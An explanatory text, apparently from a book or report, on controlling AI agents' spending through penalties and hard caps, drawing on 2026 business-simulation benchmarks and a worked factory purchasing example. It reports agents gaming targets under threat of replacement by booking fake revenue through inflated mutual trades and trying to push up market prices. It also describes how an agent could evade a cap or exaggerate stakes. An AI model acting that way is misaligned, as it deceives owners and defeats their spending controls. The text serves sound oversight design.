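In several tests in 2026, language models ran simulated businesses. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents run two farms, two coffee roasters and two shops for 90 simulated days. Each firm starts with $7,000. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other firms. The table gives averages over three runs for five of the eight models tested. The last column gives the real cost of running the model, which is not part of the simulated accounts.

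| Model | Simulated net income | Real cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $156 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $20 |

A simple program with fixed rules earned $3,163. The income depends on prices and customers that the researchers invented, so none of it could pay the real bill. If it were real money, most of the models would comfortably break even.

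Sugiura and colleagues also found that agents can inflate the figures that net accounting depends on. They told both roasters to reach a target within 30 days or be replaced. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and the model running the rival varied. When GPT-6 Astra ran both and the target was $20,000 of revenue, each firm sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 of revenue. As the rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro accepted such swaps in all three of its runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in two of three, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused.

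A target for net income led to a similar trick. Two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other a kilogram of unroasted coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each booked a profit of nearly $12,000 and recorded the coffee it had bought as an asset worth $12,000. Inflated swaps took place in six of 12 runs with this target, but in only one when the simulation revalued stock at market prices at the end. The two agents then tried to raise the market price itself by holding back sales to shops and trading with each other at the highest price the revaluation accepted. Adding a one-sentence audit warning or fraud ban to the prompt stopped the trades at inflated prices.

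A penalty on net cost that relied on booked income would have rewarded these swaps. Counting income only when cash was received would have excluded the $12,000 sales, because neither firm had to pay for 90 days. Gross accounting would also have counted each firm's $12,000 purchase as a cost.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 each to run online shops for a simulated year, with five runs per model. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, finishing with an average of ¥1,431,425, while three models finished with less than they started with. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. In two of them, GPT-5.5 ran out of money on day 17, before receiving any revenue. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two that earned the most kept the smallest average cash reserves. Three models that always kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh, so caution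 protected them but probably also slowed their growth.

The simulated economy charges nothing for the agent's own actions. GPT-5.6 Sol made 3,668 tool calls in an average run, and Claude Fable 5, which came second with about ¥805,000, made 1,469. By the payment rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's extra calls are worth making as long as each costs less than

(¥1,431,000 − ¥805,000) / (3,668 − 1,469) ≈ ¥285

At any higher price per call, Fable 5 would have been the more profitable model.

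The simulated software company in *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) was harder to run. Sixteen models, the newest from mid-2026, each had three attempts to manage the company for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash. The company went bankrupt in 25 of the 48 runs, and only three models finished any run with more than $1 million. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million in its best run, which cost $265 in model fees, and went bankrupt in another. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice. A fixed set of rules that used no language model made $15.8 million.

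### Agents that handled real money

A budget can limit what an agent spends without counting what it could earn. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small sums of USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The models carried out 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and answered 76 financial questions for which they could buy live data. The benchmark tests how well agents spend money, and they had no way to earn any.

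The best three models completed 79 of the 80 payment tasks with no payment or budget errors. But when a seller asked for a second payment for data that an agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had done best at managing a simulated coffee business, paid all nine.

The budgets in this test covered data purchases but not the cost of running the model. On an average research question, Claude Fable 5.2 spent $0.0068 on data and used $2.20 of computing. A penalty on payments from its wallet would have applied to only 0.3% of the answer's cost. For GPT-6 Luna, which is much cheaper to run, it would have applied to about 42%. The researchers estimated waste by counting the whole cost of each failed payment task and a share of the cost of each imperfect research answer. With spending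 divided equally between the two kinds of task, waste ranged from $21 in every $100 for Fable 5.2 to $71 for GPT-6 Luna.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) put six agents on the open internet, where they could write, publish and sell things. The agents had to cover their running costs, including each call to a model, from a limited balance, and an agent whose balance ran out counted as dead. The starting balance was $600, and it ran out before any agent earned enough to keep going. In May 2026 the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5, the first income any of the agents had earned by itself.

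Under the break-even condition, that sale would have paid for a third of one day's allowance. At one stage an agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. Masumori and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the agents, which were worse at finding useful work than at doing assigned work, and partly to the internet, where phone checks and tests for human users kept them out of many ways of earning. The shortage of money made the agents save, wait and change their plans, and the researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape control. The researchers had deliberately removed a standard instruction against self-preservation and acquiring resources, but people supervised the agents and could stop any of them.

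Four of the six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than the models that did best in the coffee simulation. Newer agents may therefore earn more than these six did, so an owner can't rely on an empty account to stop them.

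## Testing the penalty and deciding whether to add a hard cap

A penalty that works on small tasks can fail on large ones, so an auditor has to test it at large stakes. The simplest test is to run the agent on a task in a simulator, multiply the reward for success by 10, 100 and 1,000, and plot what the agent spends at each value. The penalty, the costs of the options and their chances of success all stay the same. The auditor should take the spending figures from the simulated bank's records, since the agent's own may be incomplete.

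A language model trained with a penalty needs two versions of the test. The first changes the task's value in the prompt to show how the finished model responds to a larger stake. The second trains new copies with larger rewards to show how the penalty then affects what they learn.

### Reading the plot

Spending can stay flat as the stake rises for several reasons. The penalty may scale with the stake, for example because each task has its own penalty rate. The cheapest plan may work so well that nothing else is worth buying, or the only useful purchase may need a stake above the tested range. If the agent is a language model, the stake given in the prompt may not affect its choices. The auditor can narrow these down by adding an expensive option that is clearly better. Suppose a nearly free plan works half the time and a $10,000 plan always works. At λ = 1, a maximiser buys the $10,000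 plan at any stake above about 20,000. If spending hasn't changed at a stake of a million, either the penalty scales with the stake or the stake doesn't affect the agent's choices.

Slow growth can be safe or unsafe, depending on whether each tenfold increase in the stake adds to spending or multiplies it. If spending goes from $23 to $46 to $69, it rises by $23 each time, and three more tenfold increases would bring it to $138. If it goes from $25 to $116 to $539, it grows by a factor of about 4.6 each time, and three more increases would bring it to about $54,000. Both forecasts assume that no new option becomes worth buying at the higher stakes.

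A jump means that a large purchase has become worthwhile or that the agent has accepted a step penalty. If the jump lies between stakes of 100,000 and 1 million, a tester can locate it to within about 8% with five more tests, each at the geometric mean of the remaining range's endpoints.

Spending that climbs towards a limit and stays just below it suggests a barrier penalty or a hard cap. The auditor can tell them apart by adding a small charge that doesn't appear in the agent's records. A working cap will block the charge, but if there is only a barrier penalty, it will go through and push spending past the limit.

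### Prizes, bad runs, accounts and earnings

The reward-scaling test makes success more valuable without changing its probability. To test how the agent responds to rare large prizes, the auditor keeps the expected value of an offer fixed and makes the prize larger and less likely. A one-in-ten chance of $100,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 million and a one-in-a-million chance of $10 billion all have an expected value of $10,000. An agent with unbounded utility spends the same amount on each, while one with a suitable bound stops spending as the prize grows.

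Average resource use can hide a few runs that use far more than the rest, so the auditor should also report the average for the top 1% of runs. This takes many runs. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of very high use, a test of 1,000 runs will include no such run 37% of the time, and a test of 3,000 will include none 5% of the time.

To test whether the agent divides its spending among accounts, the auditor gives it ten accounts or lets it start helpers, and compares total spending with that of an agent with one account. To test whether the agent uses earnings to spend more, the auditor gives it goods to sell or paid work to do. If gross spending rises, the agent is using the income to offset the penalty or to keep spending after its account is empty.

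### A purchasing agent with a $500 limit

Suppose a factory uses an agent to order parts and wants it to spend no more than $500 on any task. A missing part may cost the factory $50, $5,000 or, if the whole plant would stop, $5 million. The agent has the same options each time:

| Delivery | Chance of arriving in time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 |
| Standard | 90% | $40 |
| Express | 99% | $400 |
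| Chartered plane | 99.9% | $20,000 |

The designer measures value in dollars and sets λ = 1. The agent chooses standard delivery for the $50 task and express for the $5,000 task. It still chooses express when the $5,000 reward is multiplied by 10 or by 100. Multiplying it by 1,000 makes the task worth $5 million, and the agent charters the plane. The same multipliers applied to the $50 task would have reached only $50,000 and missed the switch to a charter. The test therefore has to include the largest stake the agent will face.

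The auditor then adds two offers. One is a $2,000 prototype with a one-in-a-million chance of saving the factory $10 billion. The other is from an importer that is as reliable as standard delivery and charges $20, with a 2% chance of a further $900 customs charge. The importer's expected cost is $38, so it looks slightly cheaper than standard delivery, but its worst 1% of runs cost $920 each.

The designer tries two repairs. The first divides each task's value by its maximum, caps the result at 1 and sets λ = 0.002, which limits expected cost to $500. The second keeps these settings and subtracts another 20 units if a task's total bill exceeds $500.

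| Check | λ = 1, values in dollars | Values scaled to 1, λ = 0.002 | With 20 units for an overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks worth $50, $5,000 and $5 million | $40, $400, $20,000 | $40, $40, $40 | $40, $40, $40 |
| Prototype | Buys | Refuses | Refuses |
| Importer, for the $50 task | Uses | Uses | Refuses |
| Importer, if the agent thinks the customs risk is 0.1% | Uses | Uses | Uses |

The first repair removes the jump and the gamble on the prototype, but it also makes the agent spend too little. For the $5 million task, express delivery would cost another $360 and raise the chance of success by nine percentage points, which is worth $450,000 to the factory. The agent doesn't choose it, even though the total cost of $400 is within the limit. It would choose express if λ were below 0.00025, but then it would also spend $400 on the $50 task.

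The second repair makes the importer unattractive because a 2% chance of losing 20 units lowers its score by 0.4. If the agent mistakenly thinks the chance is 0.1%, the score falls by only 0.02, and the importer again scores higher than standard delivery, even with both repairs in place.

The overrun penalty has to apply to the task's total spending, because if the importer splits the $920 into two invoices of $460, neither passes $500. It also has to be based on gross spending, or the agent could sell $20,000 of spare parts and charter the plane with no penalty.

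With values in dollars, no single λ makes the agent choose the best delivery under $500 even on just the two larger tasks. It chooses express for the $5,000 task only if λ is below 1.25, and it rejects the plane for the $5 million task only if λ is above about 2.3. Setting λ separately for each task would solve this, provided someone knew what each task was worth.

### When no price matches a cap

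Sometimes no price can reproduce a cap even on a single task. Suppose an agent has three plans:

| Plan | Cost | Value | Score at price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle plan | 5 | 4 | 4 − 5λ |
| Expensive plan | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10λ |

With a cap of 5, the agent chooses the middle plan. No penalty rate λ produces the same choice, because the agent prefers the middle plan to doing nothing only if λ < 0.8, and to the most resource-intensive plan only if λ > 1.2. It chooses the most resource-intensive plan when λ is below 1 and does nothing when λ is above 1.

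The middle plan loses because the first 5 units of resources add only 4 units of value, while the next 5 add 6. TurnTrout proves in Lemma 3 that any plan that is best at some penalty rate is also best under some limit, but the reverse is not always true.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with a continuous range of plans. Rewritten in terms of value and resource use, their example gives each plan x, between 0° and 90°, a value of 1 − cos x and a resource use of sin x. With a limit of 0.5 on resource use, the best plan is x = 30°. Any penalty below 1 per unit of resource sends the agent to x = 90°, where it uses twice the limit, and any penalty above 1 sends it to x = 0°, where it uses nothing. Even a penalty equal to the limit's shadow price, about 0.58, leads to the plan at 90°. A suitable penalty does exist when each further unit of resource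 adds less value than the one before, as with the mapping agent.

A suitable penalty weight can still be hard to find. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. When they let the weight adjust during training, the classifier reached the target at 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried. With an adjusting weight, accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight.

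An agent can get round the gap between plans by randomising. If it flips a fair coin to choose between doing nothing and the expensive plan, its average cost is 5 and its average value is 5, which is better than the middle plan's 4. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, in the repeated decision problems it studies, the best trade-off among K quantities needs a mixture of at most K fixed policies, so two are enough to balance value and cost.

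A fixed penalty doesn't make the agent choose the right mixture of plans. At λ = 1, doing nothing and following the resource-heavy plan both score 0, so every mixture of them does too. An agent that always follows the resource-heavy plan is therefore maximising its objective. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to believe that the right fixed weights solve the constrained problem.

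Randomising also keeps only the average cost within the cap. Half the runs cost 10, which is twice that. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) adds that randomised decisions are hard to justify to the people they affect, for instance when a website chooses at random what each visitor sees. A factory manager might also object if a coin flip decided whether to order a part.

### An enforced budget compared with a penalty

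In *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, Mguni, Yang and colleagues compared an enforced budget with a reward penalty on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes for 24 hours, an agent could give fast-acting insulin, long-acting insulin or no insulin. The aim was to keep blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

One agent had a budget of 40 doses and could see how many remained. Once they ran out, the simulator blocked any further dose. The other agent had no budget or count of remaining doses. Instead, the researchers subtracted 0.1 from its reward for each unit of the budgeted resource it used. Both agents had the same learning method, patient, safety checks and 200,000 training steps. The table gives averages over five simulated days.

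| | Enforced budget | Penalty of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 40.0 | 82.6 |
| Time with blood sugar in range | 91.04% | 96.67% |
| Total reward | −28.27 | −28.99 |

The penalised agent used more than twice the budget. Its 42.6 extra doses kept blood sugar in range for another 5.63% of the day, about 7.6 doses per percentage point. Neither agent let blood sugar fall below the range.

The experiment shows that an agent can learn to do well within an enforced budget, but it is a weak test of penalties. It compares one training run of each kind and reports only one penalty rate. A higher rate might have brought the number of doses close to 40. The penalised agent also had no way to see that 40 mattered, so the two agents differed in the information they had as well as in how they were controlled. The result for the enforced budget is firmer, because the agent used exactly 40 doses in each of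 five training runs.

Mguni and colleagues also tested two methods that learn about the budget through a cost signal. Both gave too little insulin and kept blood sugar in range only 11% to 12% of the time. The researchers don't attribute these results to the cost signal, because a similar method without one reached only 13%, and all three updated their policies far less often than the successful methods.

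### Turner's case for a trade-off

TurnTrout compared his impact penalty with a constraint, under which the AI picks the best plan whose impact is within a limit. He prefers the penalty, which he calls a trade-off, because it tends to delay catastrophic plans as the designer relaxes it and takes diminishing returns into account.

Suppose a reasonable plan has a value of 0.9 and an impact of 10, and a catastrophic plan has a value of 0.91 and an impact of 20. If the designer gradually raises a limit on impact, the AI chooses the reasonable plan when the limit reaches 10 and the catastrophic one when it reaches 20. With a penalty, the choice depends on the exchange rate R, the amount of impact the AI will accept per unit of value. The AI chooses the reasonable plan when R reaches 10/0.9, or about 11. It switches to the catastrophic plan, which adds 10 impact for only 0.01 more value, when R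 reaches 10/0.01, or 1,000. The safe range therefore spans a factor of 90 with the penalty and a factor of 2 with the limit.

This advantage depends on diminishing returns. In the three-plan example, a designer who lowers the penalty goes straight from doing nothing to the highest-impact plan, while one who raises a limit reaches the middle plan first. TurnTrout's buffer condition rules out jumping to a catastrophe this way, but the designer has to know that the condition holds. He grants that a limit needs a simpler condition, since the impact of the lowest-impact catastrophe only has to exceed the reasonable plan's by a large enough factor.

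His constraint is also a rule inside the AI, which applies it using its own estimates of impact. If the AI estimates a plan's impact at 5 when the true figure is 50, it breaks a limit of 10 without detecting it. A spending limit enforced by the payment system doesn't depend on the AI's estimates, so it holds even when they are wrong.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements that can't be traded away. They also argue that a stated limit makes it easier to hold people to account. Raising a limit from $500 to $5,000 is an obvious policy change, while lowering λ from 0.002 to 0.0002 can pass for routine tuning. But the constraints they discuss mostly apply during training, and they admit that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it in use.

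A hard cap can block worthwhile spending. At a $500 cap, the factory can't charter the plane for the $5 million task, though the plane adds $45,000 of expected value for another $19,600. A cap can also stop a job halfway. If a repair costs $600 and payments stop at $500, the factory has spent $500 and still has a broken machine. An agent that can see its remaining budget may avoid starting such a job.

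### Using a price and a cap together

The factory gets better results from combining the original price, λ = 1, with a hard cap of $500:

| Value of task | Price only | Cap only | Price and cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $40 | $400 | $40 |
| $5,000 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| $5 million | $20,000 | $400 | $400 |

With only a $500 cap, the agent spends $400 to avoid a $50 loss, because its objective doesn't penalize spending under the cap. Adding a penalty prevents this waste, and the cap stops the large purchase, so the designer no longer has to find one penalty rate that does both.

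The penalty rate λ should reflect what the money would be worth elsewhere. If values are in dollars and a dollar saved is worth a dollar, λ is 1. If the factory could earn another 20 cents on each dollar by investing it, λ is 1.2. The agent would then not order the $50 part, because standard delivery adds $45 of expected value but incurs a penalty of $48.

The cap depends on the largest loss the owner can tolerate, whatever the task is worth. If some charges can arrive late, the cap has to be lower than that loss. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that its hard limits take a little time to act, so spending can slightly exceed them, and that its spending alerts don't stop anything. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that after a cap takes effect, requests already under way still finish, and storage and running machines keep incurring charges. It advises customers to consider setting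 the cap slightly below their true limit. If late charges at the factory could reach $60, a true limit of $500 calls for a cap of $440, which still allows express delivery.

A cap works better if the system checks the largest possible bill before it lets the agent commit to anything. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) describes how to do this for calls to a language model. Before each call, a program counts the input tokens, assumes the highest price for each and the longest allowed answer, and sets that amount aside. In the guide's example, a support ticket has a budget of $0.02 and the first reply costs $0.01. A second reply could cost

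(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146

so the program stops, even though the second reply might cost only $0.01. If a call fails and its cost is unknown, the program keeps the money set aside and ends the run.

The same rule would block the factory's importer. Its average bill is $38, but its largest possible bill is $920, so the system refuses the order however unlikely the agent thinks that bill is. The rule works only if someone knows the largest possible bill. The example controller counts only tokens, so its budget doesn't cover separate charges for tools such as web search.

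The cap also has to cover everything that draws on the same money. A $500 cap on each task still allows $100,000 of spending over 200 tasks, so the factory needs a monthly cap as well. Google Cloud applies each cap to one service in one project, so two services with $500 caps can together spend $1,000. When several agents share a budget, OpenAI advises a single store that checks the balance and sets money aside in one operation, so that two agents can't reserve the same dollars.

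Once the price and the cap are set, the auditor repeats the reward-scaling test. Spending should respond to the price at low stakes and never exceed the cap, even at high stakes. The auditor should also test the cap without the agent, by having a simple script try to pay $501. If the cap blocks many ordinary tasks, the owner should check whether the cap is too low or the agent's values are too high.

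In rare cases such as the plane, the agent can ask a person to raise the cap. That person should take the $5 million figure from the factory's own records, because an agent that exaggerates the stake would exaggerate it in the request too. The agent itself must not be able to change the cap. On the $5 million task, the plane scores 25,400 units higher than express delivery under the agent's objective, so the agent would gain by removing the cap or finding a second bank card.
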